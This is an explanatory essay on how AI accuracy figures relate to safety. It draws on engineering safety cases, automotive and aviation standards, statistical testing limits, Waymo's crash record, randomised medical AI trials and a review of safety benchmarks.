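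They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as an exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the subject consented. They still think making a model refuse all nude images is worth the trade-off. A rule can therefore be sensible without any knowledge of the context, and the threshold formula used for TB screening explains why. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests of some type comes from a person who intends harm. If helping that person is 50 times as bad as refusing an innocent one, the model should refuse only when the chance of harmful intent is at least 1 in 51, so it should answer these requests. If helping is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001, and the model should refuse them all.

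The argument from missing context therefore shows that a model can't tell good uses from bad ones when the requests look identical. It doesn't show that developers should never restrict a model, or that accuracy is irrelevant to other risks, such as wrong medical advice. A law teacher commenting on the essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, added that governments still regulate the safety of aeroplanes and medicines in ordinary use, even though criminals can misuse them too.

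Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with many of the essay's points but thought blanket statements for or against working on the model were unhelpful. The best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or the conditions of use.

The two sides disagree less than their titles imply, because O'Keefe defines a "model property" by where it makes sense to intervene. Fitting better brakes makes a car safer, but no engineer would certify the car by testing only the brakes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models and testing them with simulated attacks is not useless. O'Keefe's reply is a good reason to keep improving models, but it doesn't establish that testing a model can show that its use will be safe.

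Dobbe goes further than either side and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. If "safe" means safe in every possible use, he is right, but hardly any product could pass that test. A narrower claim, such as that a company can safely use a certain model to draft letters for staff to check, is not contradictory. Others can examine it because it specifies the use and the people involved. So Dobbe shows only that developers must state the context before they claim safety. Accuracy may matter a great deal once they have done so.

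### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), a paper from the University of York, offers a way to connect tests of models with the safety of particular uses. It calls the traditional approach "downstream" safety, because that approach assesses a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home might need a limit on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Frontier AI developers mostly work on "upstream" safety. They ask what a model can do in general, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack, and add safeguards to the model itself.

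The car industry has some experience of assessing a part before anyone knows how it will be used. One of its standards allows for this, calling such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the York researchers advised on the assessment of one, an electric motor. A carmaker could fit one motor to each wheel, use motors only at the back, or put one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel. The researchers found that covering every possibility was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

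The lack of context also makes upstream test results hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safeguards, have succeeded tens of per cent of the time in some evaluations. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all operations and the second is a share of jailbreak attempts. If 1 in 100,000 requests is an attempted jailbreak and 30% of attempts succeed, there will be 3 successes per million requests, and other safeguards may stop some of those from causing harm.

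For another use, 30% could be far worse than it sounds, because an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer's test result is the same in both cases, but the uses differ in how often people attack, how many attempts they get and what they can do with the answer. The developer can't learn any of these from the model alone.

McDermid and colleagues still want the upstream tests, but as part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Evidence about the general-purpose model would support an argument about the whole system. For example, upstream research has shown that models can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. The engineers of a driverless car trained in France would turn that general warning into specific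 questions, such as whether the car would misread German road signs and whether those signs are the same size as French ones, so that it can recognise them from the same distance. An accuracy figure for sign recognition becomes useful evidence once someone has asked such questions.

Upstream tests can also reveal dangers that no single deployer would notice. Two safeguards built on the same model, or on different models with the same training data, may fail on the same cases. McDermid and colleagues see this as a weakness of plans to use one AI system to show that another is safe. The problem can extend across whole industries. If the booking systems for trains, ferries and flights all depended on one model, a single fault could stop all three at once, even if each operator could have coped with a failure of its own system alone.

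## How can an accuracy requirement be derived from a safety goal?

An accuracy figure alone is weak evidence of safety, but engineers can derive an accuracy requirement from a safety goal. They start with a harm, decide how often they will tolerate it, and calculate how often the model may be wrong. The requirement applies only to that model in that system. This is compatible with Leveson's argument that reliable parts can form an unsafe system, because the calculation starts from the whole system and includes whatever else could prevent the harm.

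### From collisions to missed pedestrians

Suppose a driverless vehicle meets a pedestrian in its path twice an hour, and its makers will tolerate at most one collision per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ an hour. (These are invented numbers.) A detector watches for pedestrians through a camera. When it misses one, a backup brake with its own sensor still stops the vehicle 99% of the time. A collision happens only when both fail, so the hourly rate is

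encounters per hour × detector's miss rate × backup's miss rate

and the detector's miss rate, m, must satisfy

2 × m × 0.01 ≤ 0.000001

so m can be at most 0.00005. The detector may miss 5 of every 100,000 pedestrians, which means it needs a sensitivity of 99.995%. False alarms need a separate limit, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a crash behind it.

Only m, the detector's miss rate, describes the model. If the vehicle had no backup, the detector could miss no more than 5 in 10 million pedestrians. If the vehicle kept its backup but stayed on motorways, where it met a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, a detector that missed 1 in 10 pedestrians would be good enough.

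### The York method, from hazard to safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021), from the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and publishes the complete case.

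The work begins before anyone considers machine learning. SMIRK's team identified two hazards: the car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something harmless, which they call ghost braking. They therefore required the system to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. The six stages then run as follows:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which part of the system's safety requirement the model must carry, without choosing a metric yet. A human supervisor or a conventional backup can reduce its share. SMIRK's model must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar shows one less than four seconds from impact.
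2. Requirements: they turn this into numbers for performance, and for robustness to changes such as lighting or a person's pose. Hawkins and colleagues warn against generic measures, because reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70. SMIRK had to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres.
3. Data: they specify what the images must cover and how to label them. Labels affect the result here too. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease model whose errors fell by 30% when specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.
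4. Training: they build the model and test it on data they have set aside for the purpose.
5. Verification: they test it again on data that had no influence on training. SMIRK's team kept all its images of children for this stage.
6. Deployment: they put the model into the whole system, test that system in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether their assumptions still hold in use. If they assumed daylight, for example, the car should measure the light and hand over to the driver at dusk.

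Each stage of AMLAS produces a written argument that its results are good enough, and together these arguments form the safety case for the model. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development. AMLAS does emphasise development, but its last stage also requires monitoring.

SMIRK scored 94.4% on the verification images, above the target of 93%. It braked in all 25 simulated encounters but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car. Both runs met the test's criterion because it only required SMIRK to brake.

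The weak point is the 93% target, which Borg and colleagues took from an illustrative example in AMLAS and checked that it worked in their simulator. They did not calculate it from a tolerable number of collisions. AMLAS doesn't supply that number either, because domain experts or regulators are supposed to provide the acceptable level of risk at the start. A team can therefore complete all six stages carefully and still have an arbitrary target.

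If the vehicle in the invented example missed 7% of the pedestrians it met, it would hit one about every 700 hours. SMIRK's 7% is not directly comparable because it applies to single images. A car takes many images of the same pedestrian, so one miss may do no harm. SMIRK's team tried to allow for this by limiting the share of five-image sequences that may contain two or more misses. The limit is 1% in the specification but 3% in the table of results, and one of these is presumably a slip. The observed figure was 2.3%, so SMIRK passes only under the 3% limit.

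The team also had to trade one hazard against the other. The model alone produced too many false positives, so they added a "safety cage" that rejects images unlike the training data. Within 80 metres, the cage cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for each false positive removed. Borg and colleagues give a reason to worry more about ghost braking: a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can't undo an unwanted emergency stop. They don't say whether that makes ghost braking nine times as bad as a missed pedestrian.

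### Where the tolerable rate comes from

Aviation regulators derived their limit on catastrophic failures from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one in 10 million hours. The regulators arbitrarily assumed that a large airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them. They therefore require that each failure capable of destroying the aircraft happen less than about once in a billion flight-hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour.

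The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two levels for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a given person living nearby. The risk from a new site should not exceed 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the aim is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). If the risk is between these levels, the operator must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr also recommended an upper risk limit of 10⁻⁴ a year, because people already accept everyday risks of that size. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and others should decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in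 Frontier AI Risk Management* that the established risk management process sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. It defines these levels on two scales, one for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and one for functions in frequent or constant use.

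| Integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The backup brake in the example, which fails 1 time in 100, is on the border between levels 1 and 2. A higher level also demands more rigorous development methods. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain that engineers have no broadly accepted statistical measure of software reliability, so they rely on methods that worked in past projects. A level 3 label on software therefore shows how carefully people built it, rather than a measured failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

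### What the road-vehicle standards add

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It assigns its own integrity levels, A to D, according to how severe an injury the malfunction could cause, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent the accident. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in heavy rain may be working as designed, in which case the standard doesn't cover the failure.

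ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, in which a sensor limitation or a gap in the specification makes the car behave dangerously. If the risk is too high, they change the function, perhaps by restricting where it operates. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain.

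ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says engineers should derive the AI's safety requirements from sources including the wider system's safety requirements, the range of possible inputs and any weaknesses found in use. If the AI can't meet its requirements, engineers must revise them or the surrounding design.

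*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a design that relies less on AI for safety. An AI model estimates how much charge is left in a car battery, and a bad estimate could lead to overcharging and, at worst, uncontrolled overheating. A simple non-AI monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. Engineers can then place the strictest requirements on the monitor, which is much easier to verify than the model. But if the model can fail in a way the monitor doesn't catch, the model needs its own safety requirement.

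None of this tells a manufacturer how to get from a tolerable number of injuries to a tolerable error rate. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 asks makers of highly automated cars to do this but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes they have already done it. Their own framework, which BMW used for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, fills the gap with a formula like the one for the pedestrian:

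injuries per hour = rate of the scenario × chance of the wrong response × chance of a collision × chance of injury

In one illustration, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once every 50 hours. If the system doesn't react, a collision is certain, and 1 collision in 10 is fatal. The limit for this scenario is 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour, so the system may fail to react at most 5 times in 10 million such encounters.

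The formula can also show that a requirement is unnecessary or unrealistic. Werling and colleagues accept the risk of a tree falling just in front of the car because this is so rare in a traffic jam. In another example, they drop automatic lane changes from the product because the sensors seem unlikely to reach the required reliability.

Methods for deriving requirements are less developed for other uses of AI in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles, including the danger that a slow model delays the steering, and finds the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete. Outside the car industry, many measures aren't linked to a tolerable level of harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms*, reviewed 791 measures of properties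 such as fairness and privacy, and found that many came with no guidance on setting a meaningful threshold.

### When two safeguards fail together

Like the storm forecast and radar example, the pedestrian calculation assumes that the two safeguards' misses are unrelated. If fog impairs both sensors, so that the backup catches only half of the pedestrians the detector misses, the collision rate becomes 2 × 0.00005 × 0.5, or 5 collisions per 100,000 hours. That is 50 times the target, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

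Fog can cause this problem even if it is rare. Suppose it affects 2% of encounters but accounts for 80% of the detector's misses, and the backup catches 50% of pedestrians in fog and 99% in clear air. The collision rate is then about 40 times the target. Yet the problem would be hard to see in a test that covered all encounters, because the backup would still catch 98% of pedestrians.

Werling and colleagues describe a similar problem with rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. An engineer who treated the two effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk. The traffic-jam system in their example does not switch on in rain.

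The same difficulty arises when a system checks the same scene repeatedly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of camera frames and uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian in one frame, it probably hides them in the next four too, so the extra frames improve accuracy very little.

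### How much testing is enough?

If n independent trials all succeed, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate, and it falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

To show that the pedestrian detector misses no more than 5 in 100,000 pedestrians, its makers would need 3 / 0.00005, or 60,000, encounters without a miss. At two encounters an hour, that is 30,000 hours of driving. A single miss would raise the number to about 95,000 encounters. The encounters must also be independent, so 60,000 frames showing a few hundred pedestrians would not be enough. SMIRK braked in all 50 of its simulated encounters, 25 of which were random variations. By the same rule, this could at best show that it misses no more than 6% of pedestrians.

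Testing the whole vehicle against its target of 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million hours without a collision, and testing the detector alone would take 99% less time. But the makers must also show that the backup catches 99% of the pedestrians that the detector misses, which requires about 300 such misses without a backup failure. At 5 misses per 100,000 encounters, collecting them would also take 3 million hours of driving. The makers can avoid this by staging misses on a test track or in a simulator, or by assuming that the backup works as well on those cases as on any others.

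*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument about aircraft. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers. Using several independently written programs could allow each to be less reliable, but engineers would have to show that the programs don't fail on the same inputs, which takes testing on the same infeasible scale.

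Werling and colleagues are more optimistic. They imagine a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their misses are independent, the combination fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Estimating that rate without assuming independence would take about 100,000 encounters. The hundredfold reduction comes from the assumption, as Butler and Finelli would have predicted. Werling and colleagues treat independence as a first step and then model the conditions that affect several sensors at once. This is an improvement, but the model can include only the shared causes that somebody has thought of or found in the data.

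*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, gives the best-known calculation for cars on the road. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

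### What driverless fleets have recorded

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost that far. Its fleet had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company says it uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready, and treats the crash record as a check afterwards.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
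|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Luck could explain part of the gap because the count is so small, but even a long-run rate that would normally produce nine such crashes is about 85% below the benchmark. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo was no worse.

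The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it towards the districts where its taxis drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury figure, because a national study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The comparison for serious injuries has no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. On the other hand, Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms it.

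The percentages also depend on how dangerous the human drivers are. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but it is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

In its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has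 already mapped. The record is therefore good evidence about Waymo's service on those roads, but much weaker evidence about another company's cars or about driving on a motorway in fog.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical AI because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. The comparison is still informative for taxis, since a passenger who doesn't take a Waymo will probably ride with a human driver. But an average can hide who is harmed, as with the police limit on false alerts. Waymo's injury crashes were 93% below the benchmark for pedestrians but only 48% below it for rear-end collisions.

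## What does the evidence show about accuracy and harm?

Waymo's crash record measures harm directly by counting injuries on real roads, rather than inferring it from test scores. Few other uses of AI have comparable data. The best evidence elsewhere comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned people to get help from an AI system or go without. In a British trial, people given chatbots that were very good at naming illnesses did no better than people using their usual methods, such as an internet search. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support increased detection, and slightly fewer cancers were diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance.

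### Good answers that people couldn't use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the British trial, which recruited 1,298 adults. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

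The researchers also tested the models alone, by giving them the full scenario and asking the same questions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models named one, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

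Information was lost in both directions between the people and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out details the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking out the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

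The models' own errors also contributed. Llama 3 named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the wrong course of action in more than half of its attempts. Deciding whether to call an ambulance matters more for a patient's safety than naming the illness, so a test of diagnosis alone would have ranked the least safe of the three models first. The score for courses of action, however, counts calling an ambulance for a cold and staying at home with a brain haemorrhage as equally wrong. The researchers checked the direction of the errors separately and found that all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

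Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. In the second, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results on a scenario were unrelated to how often real people named a condition in it.

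The trial measured decisions about imaginary symptoms, not harm to patients. Someone with a real headache might describe it better than a volunteer working from a written scenario, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help users more or only widen the gap between the knowledge stored in the model and what the user learns.

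### Harm from what a model leaves out

A doctor who consults a model can supply medical details that a patient might omit, but the model's advice may still be dangerous if it leaves something out. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested this with 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated whether each action would do more good than harm, and how serious the harm would be if a doctor took a wrong action or failed to take a necessary one.

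The first version of the study covered 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in about 22%. But a program that always recommended doing nothing would have made a severe error in about 29%, so even the worst model was better than no advice. On a subset of 30 cases, the strongest model scored 9.7 percentage points higher for safety than ten internal medicine doctors who worked without AI.

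Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. The design of the cases explains part of that share, since omissions would make up 63.9% of severe errors for a program that picked actions at random. The rest suggests that the models were more likely to omit a necessary step than to recommend a dangerous one. Multiple-choice exams are bad at detecting omissions, because a model can select "order a blood test" from a list of options even though it might never have suggested the test unprompted.

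Scores on ordinary benchmarks gave only a rough indication of safety. The correlation with the safety score was 0.61 for GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 for LMArena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Squaring these correlations shows that each benchmark accounted for about 40% of the variation in the safety score. MedQA, the one medical benchmark in the comparison, had no statistically significant correlation with the safety score.

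A 2026 version of the study gives a severe harm 24 times the weight of a mild one, and a moderate harm 8 times. By these weights, a model that makes one severe error does more than twice as much harm as a model that makes ten mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because doctors or patients had judged a severe harm to be 24 times as bad. That is a reasonable basis for a leaderboard, but a hospital would need a better one before using the weights to decide which risks to accept.

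The 2026 version also includes a randomised study of 101 generalist doctors. Each wrote plans for two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the plans, unlike in the British trial. But many doctors barely used the model, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's.

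Doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge an answer, which may explain why they benefited when members of the public did not. But the two studies also used different models and scoring, so comparing them can't establish the reason.

The research did not follow any patients, and Wu and colleagues warn that their figures come from a scoring guide and should not be read as rates of harm in real clinics. The marking software often counted a step as missing when the model had implied it without stating it, though a doctor reading the same answer might have understood. On the other hand, an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed, which would lower the count of severe errors.

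### Wrong and confident

A model can also do well in one setting and badly in another without giving its users any warning. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports Major General Daniel Simpson's description of an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

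The 90% in the headline was the program's own estimate of how likely it was to be right in the new conditions, not a test score. An operator who trusted that estimate would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications, but there would have been about 75.

The threshold formula does not work with this kind of error because it needs real probabilities. Suppose a commander thinks attacking a wrong target is four times as bad as missing a real one. The formula gives a threshold of 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. The program's stated confidence of 90% would seem to justify an attack, but its real chance of being right is 25%, far below the threshold.

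The case is mainly an illustration. It rests on one officer's remarks, with no published number of images, and the program was experimental, so there was no harm to measure. Simpson blamed the training data. Military researchers may have many images of a weapon from one angle and very few from any other, while a driverless-car company can send out more cars to collect missing data.

Militaries usually address this problem with field testing, which Khlaaf and Myers West describe as a sequence of war games, simulations, technical assessments and finally live operations, with further checks after deployment. They compare general AI benchmarks to a single test for all types of vehicle, which no aviation regulator would accept as grounds for approving a particular aircraft.

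### A trial in which detection improved

The Swedish trial tested AI in the setting where people would use it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each X-ray and helped them spot cancers.

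| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They are a much closer proxy for harm than a score on a set of old images, because doctors often find them late.

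The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers. It was designed to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The result met this acceptance threshold because the top of the confidence interval was 18%. In a programme screening 100,000 women, the 20% margin would allow about 35 extra interval cancers.

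The design supports stronger conclusions than a test-set score. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so a difference in their results is unlikely to come from one group being older or having a better clinic. The trial also measured the combined effect of the software, the radiologists and the change from two readers to one. Software that finds a tumour on an old X-ray may do no good if the radiologist ignores its warning, and a single reader could miss cancers that a second would have caught. The researchers also followed the women after screening, so they could count cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists had noticed.

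Even here, better sensitivity does not necessarily mean less harm. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivity figures, they imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the AI group had about 77 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found afterwards.

Some of the other 66 may be cancers that would have appeared after the follow-up ended, and finding those early could be a benefit. Others might never have caused symptoms, so treating them would only do harm. Chance may account for some. Sensitivity is the same whichever explanation holds, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If AI had found the 77 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

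Some evidence suggests that the extra cancers mattered. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, but not for "in situ" cancers, which have not spread and are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. Gommers and colleagues only describe these numbers and do not claim that they reflect more than chance. Showing that AI support saves lives would take many more years of follow-up.

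The software also reduced the radiologists' workload, so a health service might reasonably adopt it even if it only matched the old system on interval cancers. That argument is weaker for a programme that normally has one reader per X-ray, because the trial compared AI with two readers.

### What safety benchmarks count

A developer can't run a two-year trial before every release of a chatbot, so most evidence about the safety of language models comes from benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by whether people already knew of a risk and whether they understood it.

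- 170 benchmarks (81%) tested only for known risks in predefined ways, for example with a fixed list of harmful requests.
- 33 looked for new forms of a risk that people had anticipated but did not fully understand.
- 5 dealt with problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but that safety tests usually ignore, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
- 2 could reveal behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

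Testing for known risks is sensible, and car makers do it in crash tests. But people can mistake a good result for evidence about risks the benchmark left out, and those risks were stated for only 34% of the benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks (68%) used single, isolated exchanges with the model. Such a benchmark could not have detected the problem in the British trial, where people failed to report their symptoms over the course of a conversation.

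The scores usually don't reflect how bad a failure is. For 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. The overall pattern is so lopsided that small coding errors would hardly change it.

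### How many failures reach people?

As with jailbreaks, a failure rate becomes more informative when combined with how often people make the kind of request that the benchmark tests. Yu and colleagues propose a simple calculation:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines to answer.

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark. The shares of real requests come from WildChat, a collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the formula, so the table below recalculates all four.

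| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Answered per million requests, recalculated | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 | 1,200 |

The formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³, for violence and extremism, and 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 9.0 × 10⁻³, for sexual content. The printed table shows sexual content as almost ten times rarer than violence and extremism, when it should be about six times as common.

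Two rows were probably mixed up. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues assign the 80.6% refusal rate to sexual content and the 84.8% rate to violence. Calculating with those rates gives the two printed results, but with the categories swapped. Whichever refusal rates are correct, sexual content comes out six to ten times as common as violence and extremism.

The corrected figures still support the main point. The refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by only 13 percentage points, yet the model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. A developer who saw only the refusal rates might give the two categories similar attention.

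But risk depends on the severity of harm as well as its frequency. Eleven answers that encourage suicide could do far more harm than 9,000 sexual stories written for adults who asked for them. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that WildChat's users resemble everyone else. Yu and colleagues accept that the data are biased and offer the results as rough estimates.

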